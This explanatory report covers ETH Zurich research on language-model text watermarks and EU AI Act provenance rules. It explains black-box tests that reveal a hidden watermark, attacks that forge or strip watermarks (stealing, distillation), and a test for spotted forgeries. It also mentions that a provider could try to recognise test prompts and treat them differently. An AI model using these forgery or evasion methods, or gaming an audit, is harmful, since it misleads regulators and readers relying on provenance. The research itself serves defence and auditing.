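# Thibaud Gloaguen's watermark research and what it implies for AI content provenance policy

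## How text watermarks work and what EU law requires

Thibaud Gloaguen is a doctoral researcher at ETH Zurich who studies text watermarks. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but a program called a detector can find it. Gloaguen works in the university's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) under Martin Vechev, and regularly publishes with Nikola Jovanović and Robin Staab. They study whether an outsider can tell that a model watermarks its text, whether forged watermarks differ from real ones, and whether a watermark can survive inside a model that anyone may download and change.

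Until recently these questions interested mainly other researchers. In August 2026 the European Union began to require companies that offer generative AI to mark its output so that machines can recognise it, and on 2 December 2026 the requirement was extended to systems that were already on the market. Both the research and the law concern provenance, which here means whether an AI model wrote a piece of content and which one. Gloaguen and his co-authors build, test and attack watermarks. He has not proposed a policy programme, so the implications for the EU's rules have to be inferred from their results.

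### The Red-Green watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about today's weather that breaks off after "cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would be a natural continuation, while "sugary" would hardly ever occur, and a random number determines which word the model writes. Text watermarks use low-stakes choices like this one.

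Much of the SRI Lab's work builds on the Red-Green watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland introduced in 2023. It depends on a watermark key, a secret number that the provider keeps. For every new token, the following happens:

1. The program takes the last few tokens of the text and combines them with the key. The number of tokens it takes is the context size, h.
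2. The result splits the vocabulary into "green" tokens, which make up a fixed share γ (gamma), and "red" tokens, which make up the rest. A different context gives a different split, and nobody without the key can recompute it.
3. The model adds a small bonus to the score of each green token, converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token as usual.

A typical bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If the green tokens together had 25% of the probability before, they have 71% afterwards. But if a single red token had 99.9%, the green ones rise only from 0.1% to about 0.7%, and the model still writes the obvious word. Factual passages and code therefore carry less of a watermark than essays do. In another of Anthropic's examples, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

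The detector does not need the model, only the key and the text. It recomputes the green list at every position and counts how many tokens fall on it. A person writing without the key hits green about γ of the time, by luck. The detector then computes a z-score, which measures how far the count lies above luck:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in ordinary text. A common threshold is 4. If the tokens behave like independent draws, unwatermarked text exceeds that threshold about 3 times in 100,000, which is the detector's false positive rate.

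With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens would contain an average of 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector counts 80, z is 30/6.1 = 4.9, and it flags the text. A text of 50 tokens with the same 40% share of green has 20 green tokens, against 12.5 expected by chance. Its z is 2.4, so the detector doesn't flag it. The watermark is equally strong in both texts, but the evidence for it grows with the square root of the length. Reaching the threshold of z = 4 takes about 134 tokens at a 40% share and 300 at 35%, which a drier text might produce.

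Changing one word also changes the green lists for the next h tokens, where h is the context size. A longer context therefore makes the watermark easier to remove by rewriting, but it also makes the lists harder for an outsider to learn and the watermark harder to forge.

### SynthID-Text

The first publicised large-scale use of a text watermark was SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind put into the Gemini app and website in 2024. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) found that most of the scheme can be understood as a modified Red-Green watermark. They start from a known variant, LeftHash with a three-token context. SynthID-Text lengthens the context to four tokens and adds tournament sampling and caching.

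Tournament sampling uses a knock-out competition between tokens instead of a fixed bonus. The model draws several candidate tokens from its own probabilities, and each candidate gets a score that depends on the key and the context. The candidates are then compared in pairs. The one with the higher score advances, and ties are broken at random.

A tournament with one round and two candidates, the smallest possible, shows the effect. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and the key gives "grey" the higher score. "Grey" then wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises to 75%. In contexts where the key gives "overcast" the higher score, the probability of "grey" drops to 25%. Over many contexts each word still averages 50%, but someone with the key can see that the higher-scoring word won more often than it would have without a watermark. The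 real scheme plays many rounds. Jovanović and colleagues describe it in Red-Green terms as a bonus that varies from token to token.

Caching switches the watermark off when a context repeats. Without caching, the watermark would push the model towards the same next word each time a phrase recurred in a response. With the default settings, the model picks the next token without using the key whenever the previous four tokens have already appeared together in the same response.

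Google DeepMind also tested the scheme on real users, in a live experiment on nearly 20 million Gemini responses that its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024. Part of the traffic went to a watermarked model, and according to Anthropic's account, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. These results are decent evidence that users don't mind the watermark, but they don't show how well it resists forgery or removal. Jovanović and colleagues studied this and found that outsiders could detect the watermark's presence and easily remove it, but that its pattern was hard to forge.

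The Australian Computer Society reported in August 2026 that Google was using SynthID on most of its AI-generated text. By late that year the design had spread beyond Google. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text with Anthropic's own key. In early December, Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that carry it, from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

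OpenAI has its own system, textGrain. According to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), it covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU, while customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface can opt in anywhere in the world. A ChatGPT text written in New York and posted on a French website will therefore normally have no watermark. Anthropic watermarks globally because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region.

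### Article 50(2) of the AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and is detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Providers are those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. The mark need not be visible to people. Article 50(4) covers visible labels and applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. For text, it covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts them if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility.

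Under Article 50(2), providers need not mark output where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The article also exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

The editing exemption is vague. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study written under contract for the Commission, Giovanni Puccetti of Italy's National Research Council points out that the Act does not define an assistive purpose. Correcting the grammar of a human text would plausibly qualify. Watermarking happens to roughly match the law here. When Claude only proofreads, it chooses so few words that the watermark may not be detectable, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

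The Act also requires marking solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only to the extent that the technology allows. How much it demands depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The feasibility condition matters a great deal because Puccetti, who sorted the available techniques into watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging and after-the-fact detection, concluded that no single one meets every requirement. Marks that survive heavy editing are open to spoofing, where a third party produces text that the detector wrongly accepts as the provider's. Unforgeable marks, such as digitally signed metadata, are easy to remove. Combining the two helps, but Puccetti notes that an attacker can strip the metadata and then alter the watermarked text.

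So the standard sets two requirements that conflict, at least with today's methods, and the feasibility clause determines how far a provider must meet each. The study gives its author's views, which the Commission does not vouch for, but the SRI Lab's measurements on SynthID-Text show the same trade-off.

The dates have changed, so older commentary is often wrong about them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, gives the current ones. Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave systems that were on the market before that day until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

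### The Code of Practice and the guidelines on text

The Act does not prescribe a technique, but a voluntary Code of Practice provides that detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have since judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that sign the code can rely on its measures. The Commission warns that other companies will have to show that their own methods are adequate, and that market surveillance authorities will assess those methods case by case.

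For most content, the Code calls for at least two layers of marking, typically signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text in a file that can hold metadata follows this rule, and the metadata must have a digital signature and a time stamp. Free-form text, such as text copied from a chat window, can't hold metadata, so one layer is enough. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version says providers must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

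Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield, who co-chaired the drafting, has defended the 200-token minimum on grounds of quality. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), she puts 200 tokens at roughly 150 words, says that the drafters discussed the minimum with major providers, and argues that watermarking harms quality only in shorter texts. Detection provides a second reason for the minimum. In the Red-Green example above, a 200-token text with 40% green tokens comfortably exceeds the detection threshold, but one with 35% scores only 3.3 and goes undetected. SynthID-Text uses different scores, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but under either method a text can be long enough for the duty to apply and still too short or too predictable for the detector to confirm the watermark.

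Signatories must also offer a detector, in principle for free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if running the detector costs them a lot. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups get free access without volume limits. Detecting AI text that has lost its mark, which the Code calls forensic detection, is optional. Slaughter and May report that the drafters considered it too immature.

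The law firm PLMJ reads the Code as restricting less reliable detectors, such as those for watermarks in free-form text, to specialists. Practice so far fits that reading. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and for some business customers. According to the summary of OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, access starts with researchers. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, but Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, lists only photos, video and audio as what it checks. For now, ordinary readers therefore have almost nowhere to get a suspicious essay checked. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this pattern "Machine-Only Transparency" and objects to it. Caution seems defensible to both methodologists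 and teachers if a weak signal could become an accusation, but it means the public benefits only through intermediaries.

Even a specialist faces the problem that each provider has its own key. Anthropic's detector cannot recognise ChatGPT's text, and the reverse holds too. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable, and they may choose how:

- a public, industry-standard interface that routes a query to the right detector
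- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector that a consortium of signatories runs
- any other solution that achieves comparable interoperability

A signpost is easier to imagine in an image than in plain text. For text, Puccetti's study proposed a central verifier that would first check for authentic metadata and, if it found none, send the text to every participating provider's detector.

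The Code also gives the Act's four adjectives particular meanings, which can differ from those in other documents. Puccetti calls a technique effective if it can tell AI text from human text. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, effectiveness under the Code depends on whether people can understand the detector's result, and correctly identifying AI content comes under reliability. For Puccetti, reliability includes how hard the watermark is to learn and forge. A provider could therefore report a "reliable" watermark after measuring its error rates on text without forged watermarks, while a regulator using Puccetti's study would also expect tests against forgers.

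The Commission's guidelines interpret Article 50. They explain which providers and systems it covers, what content falls within its scope, how the exemptions work and how a company may demonstrate compliance. The Code is more specific about the technical treatment of text. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) made them applicable only from their formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. By 5 November, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) listed them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

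### Signatories and the December deadline

On 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms. Amazon, Apple, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list of providers. Article 50(2) still applies to these companies if they offer generative systems in the EU, but they have to show the authorities that they comply without relying on the Code.

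The transitional period ended on 2 December. Press coverage from the first few days reports no enforcement case, which is unsurprising so soon after the deadline. Some expectations are high, though. The Hungarian news site Index marked the day with an article whose headline announces the end of trickery with AI (Gábor, 2026, *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*).

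## Checking whether a model's text is watermarked

Someone with the watermark key can test a single text, while an outsider without it can send the model thousands of prompts and look for regularities in the answers. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first rigorous tests that need only black-box access, meaning prompts and answers. The tests work without seeing the model's word probabilities or changing how randomly it picks words. A 2023 method needed those probabilities or an unwatermarked copy of the same model, and outsiders rarely have either.

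The tests were somewhat surprising because the designers of several schemes had promised that users could not notice the watermark. In these schemes, every word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. But a provider keeps using the same key, or a few keys, so the pattern remains when averaging over its answers.

### The Red-Green test

In a Red-Green scheme, only the last few tokens determine which tokens get a bonus next. The tester therefore holds those last tokens fixed, varies the text before them, and checks whether the model's preference stays the same.

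The tester prompts the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 7 7 7 7" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The prompts combine ten openings, which differ in the verb, with nine digits, and the tester collects 100 valid answers for each of the 90 combinations. The repeated digit fills the watermark's whole context, so it alone determines which fruits are green.

Suppose the model's favourite fruit is mango, which it normally picks half the time. With a bonus of 2, mango's share rises to 88% after sevens if it is the only green fruit. If mango is red and its main rival is green, the share drops to about 12%. The same shift appears whether the sentence begins with "I bought" or "I sold". The analysis has four steps:

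1. Convert each of the 90 shares, p, into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the watermark simply adds or subtracts a constant.
2. Flag every value that lies more than 1.96 estimated standard deviations above or below the median for its opening.
3. For each digit, count how many of the ten openings deviate in the same direction. The test statistic is the highest count minus the lowest.
4. Shuffle the 90 values at random 10,000 times and recompute the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the real one, rounded up slightly to allow for sampling error.

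If all ten openings deviate after sevens and none do after threes, the statistic is 10, which a random shuffle almost never produces. An unwatermarked model also has quirks, but they don't depend on the digit. In the paper, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detection.

### Tests for repeated outputs and for a cache

Fixed-Sampling schemes replace the model's random draws with a fixed list of numbers and start each answer at a random position in the list, without favouring any tokens. The same prompt and starting position always give the same answer, so a list with 256 positions allows at most 256 different answers to a given prompt. The tester has the model continue "This is the story of" 1,000 times and compares the first 50 tokens. An ordinary model should produce about 1,000 different continuations, while a list of 256 positions yields about 251 and one of 2,048 about 790. The tester then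 uses a standard statistical test (Mann-Whitney) to check whether the shortfall could be due to chance.

Cache-Augmented schemes store the contexts they have used and switch the watermark off when one recurs. The tester has the model repeat a long random string and then choose between mango and another fruit. The tester discards the first answer, which puts the string into the cache. The next 75 answers show the model's natural preference. For another 75, the tester makes sure the cache is empty before each answer, by waiting or switching accounts, so the watermark stays on. If the share of mangoes differs between the two rounds by more than expected by chance, the model has a cache and therefore a watermark.

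### How well the tests work

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open-weight models from the Mistral, Llama, Yi and Qwen families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each model without a watermark and with various watermarking schemes. In the main results, the median p-value fell below 0.05 only when the test matched the watermarking scheme. Using GPT-4o's November 2024 prices, they estimated that the average cost was below $3 for the Red-Green test, $0.30 for the Fixed-Sampling test and $0.10 for the cache test.

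The appendix reports weaker results. On Qwen2-7B, the Red-Green test missed two of eight settings, with median p-values of 0.117 and 0.179. The second miss is odd because that watermark used a bonus of 4, which multiplies a green token's odds by about 55. Even in settings where the median p-value passed, many single runs failed. On Llama 2 13B, the Red-Green test detected the watermark in one setting in only 54% of runs, and the cache test detected a scheme called DiPmark in about 60%. A regulator would probably want a stricter threshold than 5%, but at 1% those rates drop to 10% and 12%.

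Simple attempts to hide a watermark had little effect. The Red-Green test still detected the watermark when the model left every second answer unmarked or chose at random among three keys. According to the paper, cleverer countermeasures might defeat the tests.

SynthID-Text appeared after the first version of the paper, so it was a useful test of whether the approach extends to new designs. On a Gemma-7B model with SynthID-Text, the Red-Green test gave a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. SynthID-Text's tournament sampling replaces the fixed bonus with a variable one, but the same context still produces the same preferences.

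SynthID-Text's caching adds one condition. For an ordinary Red-Green scheme, the tester needs at least as many digits as the context has tokens, but for SynthID-Text the two numbers must match exactly. If the context is four tokens and the sentence contains six sevens, four sevens in a row have already occurred before the model reaches the fruit. SynthID-Text then treats the context as a repeat and does not watermark the fruit, which is the word the tester examines.

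The tester therefore has to estimate the context size first, by placing a varying digit further and further back until it stops affecting the answer. That takes about 5,000 extra prompts, or 50,000 for a more robust estimate. Google could make detection harder by storing contexts across several responses, but Jovanović and colleagues note that this may weaken the watermark and require more computation.

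The lab also ran the tests on three commercial models, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and found no evidence of a watermark, with p-values from 0.135 to 0.998. It later tested the Gemini 1.5 API, which developers use to access the model, and again found no evidence. That agreed with Google's statement at the time that only the Gemini app and website used SynthID-Text. The researchers did not test the app or website because they would have had to enter thousands of prompts by hand.

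### Which services mark their text now

These null results are out of date. Anthropic's list of watermarked models includes Claude Opus 3, from the family that showed no watermark in 2024. Claude's text carries the watermark whether customers use Anthropic's own API or Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

OpenAI's API watermarks text only for customers who opt in. The watermark is available for only some models, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use the detector.

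Even people who needed to know had trouble finding out whether Google watermarked text from its Gemini API. The maker of a small EU-based game, whose scenes come from Gemini, asked about this in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* Google replied that API text had no watermark and that none was planned. That answer was corrected in August 2026 to say that the text did carry SynthID. Google later added that no public or self-service tool could check text from its hosted models. Its open-source detector works only for people who run a model themselves and hold their own keys.

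Developers in the thread cite Commission guidelines that let them rely on the model provider's marking. In practice, they are relying on a forum post that they can't confirm with a detector. Scott Aaronson, who proposed this kind of watermark in 2022 and formerly worked at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" at the lack of effective tools for the public (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

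A black-box test doesn't need the provider's permission, so it could fill part of this gap, at least on whether a model watermarks its text at all. Whether it would work depends on the watermarking scheme. Gemini and Claude both use versions of SynthID-Text, so the Red-Green test is the obvious candidate, although its published success is on a local Gemma model.

Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's textGrain, gave a simplified example of how it works in an interview by 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Half the keys raise a word's probability from 50% to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, much like the one-round tournament described earlier. The Red-Green test looks for shifts of this kind, so it should in principle apply to textGrain, though a shift from 50% to 70% is smaller than those in most of the lab's experiments.

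Mistral's new scheme looks harder to detect. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which Mistral published on 2 December 2026, describes a watermark that picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. This restores variety when users repeat a prompt, which removes much of the evidence the tests collect. Mistral tried up to 64 sets. By a rough calculation, averaging over 64 independent sets shrinks the typical shift to an eighth of its size, so measuring it takes about 64 times as many answers. That would still cost only about $160 at the paper's prices, but the model's own quirks could easily hide such a small shift.

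### Can a watermark be undetectable?

The SRI Lab's blog post on SynthID-Text says that hiding a deployed watermark "is not feasible". This claim is too broad if it refers to every possible scheme. The evidence covers only the three most popular families of watermarks, and the paper acknowledges that a scheme based on an entirely new idea could escape detection.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) offers a theoretical candidate. It defines a watermark as undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the watermarked model's output from the original model's, which is much stricter than preserving the average over keys. The scheme leaves the text unwatermarked until it contains enough randomness, then uses that stretch as the context. Such a context almost never occurs twice, so a tester cannot collect a hundred answers that share it.

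Gloaguen and colleagues considered the scheme not yet practical, mainly because it generates text slowly. To see how hiding a watermark from outsiders affects the provider's ability to detect it, they modified a simpler watermark of Aaronson's so that it applies only when the preceding tokens were sufficiently surprising. A row of sevens is highly predictable, so the watermark stays off during a test like the one described above. As they raised the threshold for surprise, the outsider's test lost power, and so did the provider's detector, though more slowly. They measured this on texts of 200 tokens and left resistance to rewriting for later work.

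That trade-off is awkward under the Code of Practice, which requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. A scheme that skips predictable passages has even fewer tokens to watermark. The problem is still open in theory too. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, by Mazor, Morgan and Pass, studies undetectable watermarks for such predictable text.

Mistral reports that its detector finds 91–95% of watermarked 256-token responses at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with nearly normal variety across answers. The trade-off may therefore be smaller than it looked in 2024. But outsiders can use clues other than variety, so these results don't establish that the watermark is hard for them to detect.

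### Could the tests serve as a compliance audit?

Gloaguen and his co-authors do not propose this. In their paper, they discuss presence tests mainly as a tool for attackers, and argue that providers and "legal authorities" need realistic expectations of what a watermark can do. Still, an authority would obviously want a cheap test that does not depend on the provider's word.

A positive result is good evidence that the model's word choices depend on a hidden key, because few other causes would produce the same pattern. It would not establish compliance, because Article 50(2) also requires that the output be detectable, and the test does not measure how often the provider's detector misses marked text.

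A null result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The model may use an unfamiliar scheme, the tester may have misjudged the context size, or the test may have failed, as it did on Qwen2-7B. The tester may also have queried the wrong service. A test of ChatGPT from outside the EU would normally find nothing even if every EU user received marked text, and the same goes for a test of OpenAI's API at its default setting. A provider that wanted to cheat could also try to recognise the test's thousands of prompts about digits and fruit and treat them differently. After a null result, an authority could reasonably ask the provider for documentation, but not impose a fine.

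Authorities have a better way to check companies that signed the Code. They can generate a few hundred texts, run them through the provider's detector and count how many it flags, which tests the watermark and the detector together. The black-box tests are more useful for checking companies that have not signed and may offer no detector. They are also more useful to customers like the game developer, who could spend $3 to check an assurance from a forum.

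The main argument against publicising such tests is that knowing a model marks its text is a first step towards forging the watermark or removing it more efficiently. Some users will also switch to a model without a watermark. This objection has weakened since 2024 because providers now announce their watermarks themselves. The tests can still reveal details that companies may not publish, such as the context size and the strength of the bonus. An authority could keep those estimates confidential, but that would only slow attackers down, because the SRI Lab's code is public.

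## What it proves when a watermark is found

Even when a provider has confirmed that its model watermarks text, a positive result from its detector does not prove that the model wrote the text. Human writing occasionally passes the detection threshold by chance, and outsiders can forge a watermark (spoofing).

### False positives by chance

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays, all written by people, through a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The detector will flag about 10 of them. The chance that a flag is correct depends on how many watermarked essays the university also checks. If there are 100 and the detector finds 90, then 90 of the 100 flags are correct. If there are 10 and it finds 9, more than half of the 19 flagged essays are by students who did nothing wrong.

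A stricter threshold removes most of this problem. At z = 4, about 3 human texts in 100,000 are flagged, so only about one such batch in four would contain a false flag. However, the detector also misses more short or predictable texts. A second flagged essay by the same student strengthens the evidence, but by less than multiplying the two probabilities would imply, because people reuse their favourite phrases and a phrase that happens to be green in one essay is also green in the next.

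These figures account only for chance, but a detector can also have faults that can't be calculated in advance. In October 2026, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) found that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector. Image watermarks work differently from text watermarks, so we can infer little from this case about error rates for essays, but it is a reason to ask for error rates measured on real material.

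### Who can forge a watermark, and who gets the blame

Researchers usually assume that the forger has black-box access to the watermarked model and a language model of their own, but neither the key nor the detector. The forger collects many answers, often tens of thousands, and learns enough of the watermark's pattern to imitate it. They can then produce watermarked text on any subject, including ones the provider's model would refuse, at almost no cost per text.

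Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that forging watermarks from the leading Red-Green schemes was practical. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that their forgeries succeeded about 80% of the time.

A forged watermark most obviously harms the provider. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses an open model to write text that denies historical events, then adds a provider's watermark to it. The provider could face reputational damage, legal liability and attention from regulators. Google DeepMind's *SynthID-Image* (2025), which covers image watermarks, lists forgery and removal as an attacker's main objectives.

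Forgery can also harm customers, because some watermarks encode a user's ID and a forger who copies one could incriminate that person. And once forgery is possible, a provider can blame forgers for text that its own model wrote.

### How well SynthID-Text resists forgery

Jovanović and colleagues tried the 2024 attack on SynthID-Text in December of that year, using Llama2-7B as the watermarked model and 30,000 of its answers. A forgery counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated it as high-quality text and it fooled the detector at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The forged texts averaged about 450 tokens. To see which parts of SynthID-Text mattered, the researchers added them one at a time:

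| Watermark | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Older Red-Green schemes | above 80% |
| LeftHash with a four-token context | 15% |
| The same with tournament sampling | 9% |
| The same with caching (full SynthID-Text) | 4% |
| Full SynthID-Text, 90,000 answers | 15% |
| The same with the Bayesian detector | 5% |

As expected, the longer context made forgery much harder. Tournament sampling probably also makes it harder, because the attack is designed for watermarks that give every green token the same bonus. Caching leaves less of the watermark's pattern in the answers an attacker collects.

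Google DeepMind trains the Bayesian version of its detector on a model's watermarked answers and on human text. This version partly recognises the model's own style, which a forger's model lacks. That helps against forgers but is awkward in a dispute, because the provider can no longer calculate the false positive rate from probability and has to establish it by testing.

The researchers had not tuned their attack to SynthID-Text and asked whether a tailored attack or a much larger budget would do better. Later results are mixed. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated the 2024 attack with only 10,000 answers and forged texts of 200 tokens. Just 2–4% of the forgeries passed at a false positive rate of 1%. Their improved attack raised that to 4–13%.

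An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, had much more success with a different attack, distillation. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, at least 80% of their forgeries passed as watermarked on creative-writing prompts, but only 1–8% did on book reports. Their threshold looks loose, though, because 2–10% of texts from models that had never learned the watermark also passed, when only 0.1% should have. Unlike the SRI Lab, they did not require each forgery to meet a quality standard.

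Even so, a loose threshold can't explain a rate as high as 80%. An and colleagues conclude that "watermark presence is no longer a reliable proof of origin". The results for book reports show that conclusion is too broad for SynthID-Text, but a forger only needs the attack to work on the kind of text they want to forge. None of these experiments tested attacks on Gemini or Claude, so it is uncertain how well the deployed versions would resist them.

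Work on other schemes suggests that forgers don't always need a huge number of answers, and that strong attacks can still produce usable prose. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, reached 62% success against one watermark with only 100 pairs of example texts, although they did not test SynthID-Text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, found that the strongest forgery attack on a Red-Green watermark fooled the detector 98–100% of the time. The rate fell to 47–64% when the text also had to pass a quality check.

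Providers can respond by changing the watermark. Aremu and colleagues choose one of several keys at random for each answer and accept a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. A forger who learns from a mixture of answers tends to imitate several keys at once. In tests on Red-Green watermarks, using four keys cut forgers' success with harmful text from as much as 87% to as little as 1%. The mathematical guarantee is far weaker, limiting success only to about 42% even if the forger can't sort the answers by key and the results for the four keys are independent.

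### Gloaguen's test for forged text

Another response to forgery is to keep the watermark unchanged and examine the texts that the detector has flagged. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) showed that forgeries differ from genuine watermarked text even when both get the same detector score.

Forged text differs from text the provider watermarked because the forger has to learn the colours from collected answers. With a three-token context, a common sequence such as "at the end of" will have appeared in those answers many times, so the forger has a good idea of whether "of" is green after "at the end". A rare sequence may never have appeared, so the forger has to choose the next word without knowing its colour. The provider's program computes the colours from the key, so it handles rare sequences as easily as common ones.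 In forged text, green tokens should therefore be concentrated in common sequences.

The null hypothesis is that the provider's program generated the text with the key, and the alternative is that someone forged it. For each token t, let x_t be 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. Let y_t measure how often the token and its context occur together in a large collection of web text, which stands in for the forger's unknown collection of answers. The test statistic is the correlation between the two:

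S = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_t − x̄)² · Σ(y_t − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are averages over the text. In practice, Gloaguen and colleagues correlate ranks instead of raw values, so that a few extremely common phrases don't dominate the result.

S tends to be negative for genuine text, rather than zero on average. Common sequences often have only one sensible continuation, so the watermark has little influence there, and genuine text is slightly less green in those places. The size of this effect varies from text to text, and when the researchers tried to correct for it with one fixed average, the test raised too many false alarms.

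Their solution is to make a comparison text. The provider gives its own watermarked model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, has it write a new continuation, and computes S for that too. Apart from a small correction for the use of ranks, the comparison is:

Z = (S_suspect − S_fresh) / √(1/T_suspect + 1/T_fresh)

T_suspect and T_fresh are the numbers of tokens compared. If the suspect text is genuine, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±2.58 occur about 1% of the time. Suppose the two correlations differ by 0.1. With 500 tokens in each text, Z is 1.6, which is inconclusive. With 3,000 tokens in each, Z is 3.9, which is strong evidence of forgery.

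Gloaguen and colleagues tried the test on Llama2-7B with two attacks, the lab's own from 2024 ("Stealing") and a distillation attack. They joined shorter texts to reach the longer lengths. The table gives the true positive rate, here the share of forgeries that the test catches, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Attack and context size | 500 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
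| Stealing, h = 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Stealing, h = 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Stealing, h = 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Distillation, h = 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation, h = 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

A simpler version of the test skips the comparison text and measures only how common the earliest word in the context is. It worked properly only with a three-token context, where it detected 27% of forgeries at 500 tokens and 97% at 3,000.

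A forger can't easily escape detection by collecting more answers. For texts of 1,000 tokens and at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, a ninefold increase lowered the share of forgeries detected only from 94% to 87%. The rate at which genuine text was mistaken for forged text stayed at its target when the researchers inserted human passages making up as much as 20% of the text, or paraphrased it with software.

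Jovanović and colleagues also ran the test on 2,000 attempts to forge the SynthID-Text watermark. It caught forgeries about as well as it had on older schemes, with the false positive rate at its intended level. All of these attempts used the Stealing attack, so the result doesn't cover the distillation attack that An and colleagues later used so successfully on creative writing.

### What the test cannot settle

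Length is the main practical obstacle, since 3,000 tokens is about 2,250 words, much longer than a typical social media post. At 200 tokens, the Code of Practice's minimum for watermarking free-form text, the stronger version of the test detected only 3–25% of forgeries in a separate run. An investigator can combine many posts from one source, but must first show that they share that source.

Only the provider can run the test, because it requires the key and, in its stronger version, the watermarked model. A journalist or a defendant would have to rely on the provider's account of the result. A negative result also doesn't prove that the text is genuine. The test treats text as genuine unless the evidence of forgery is strong enough, so a short forgery will usually pass.

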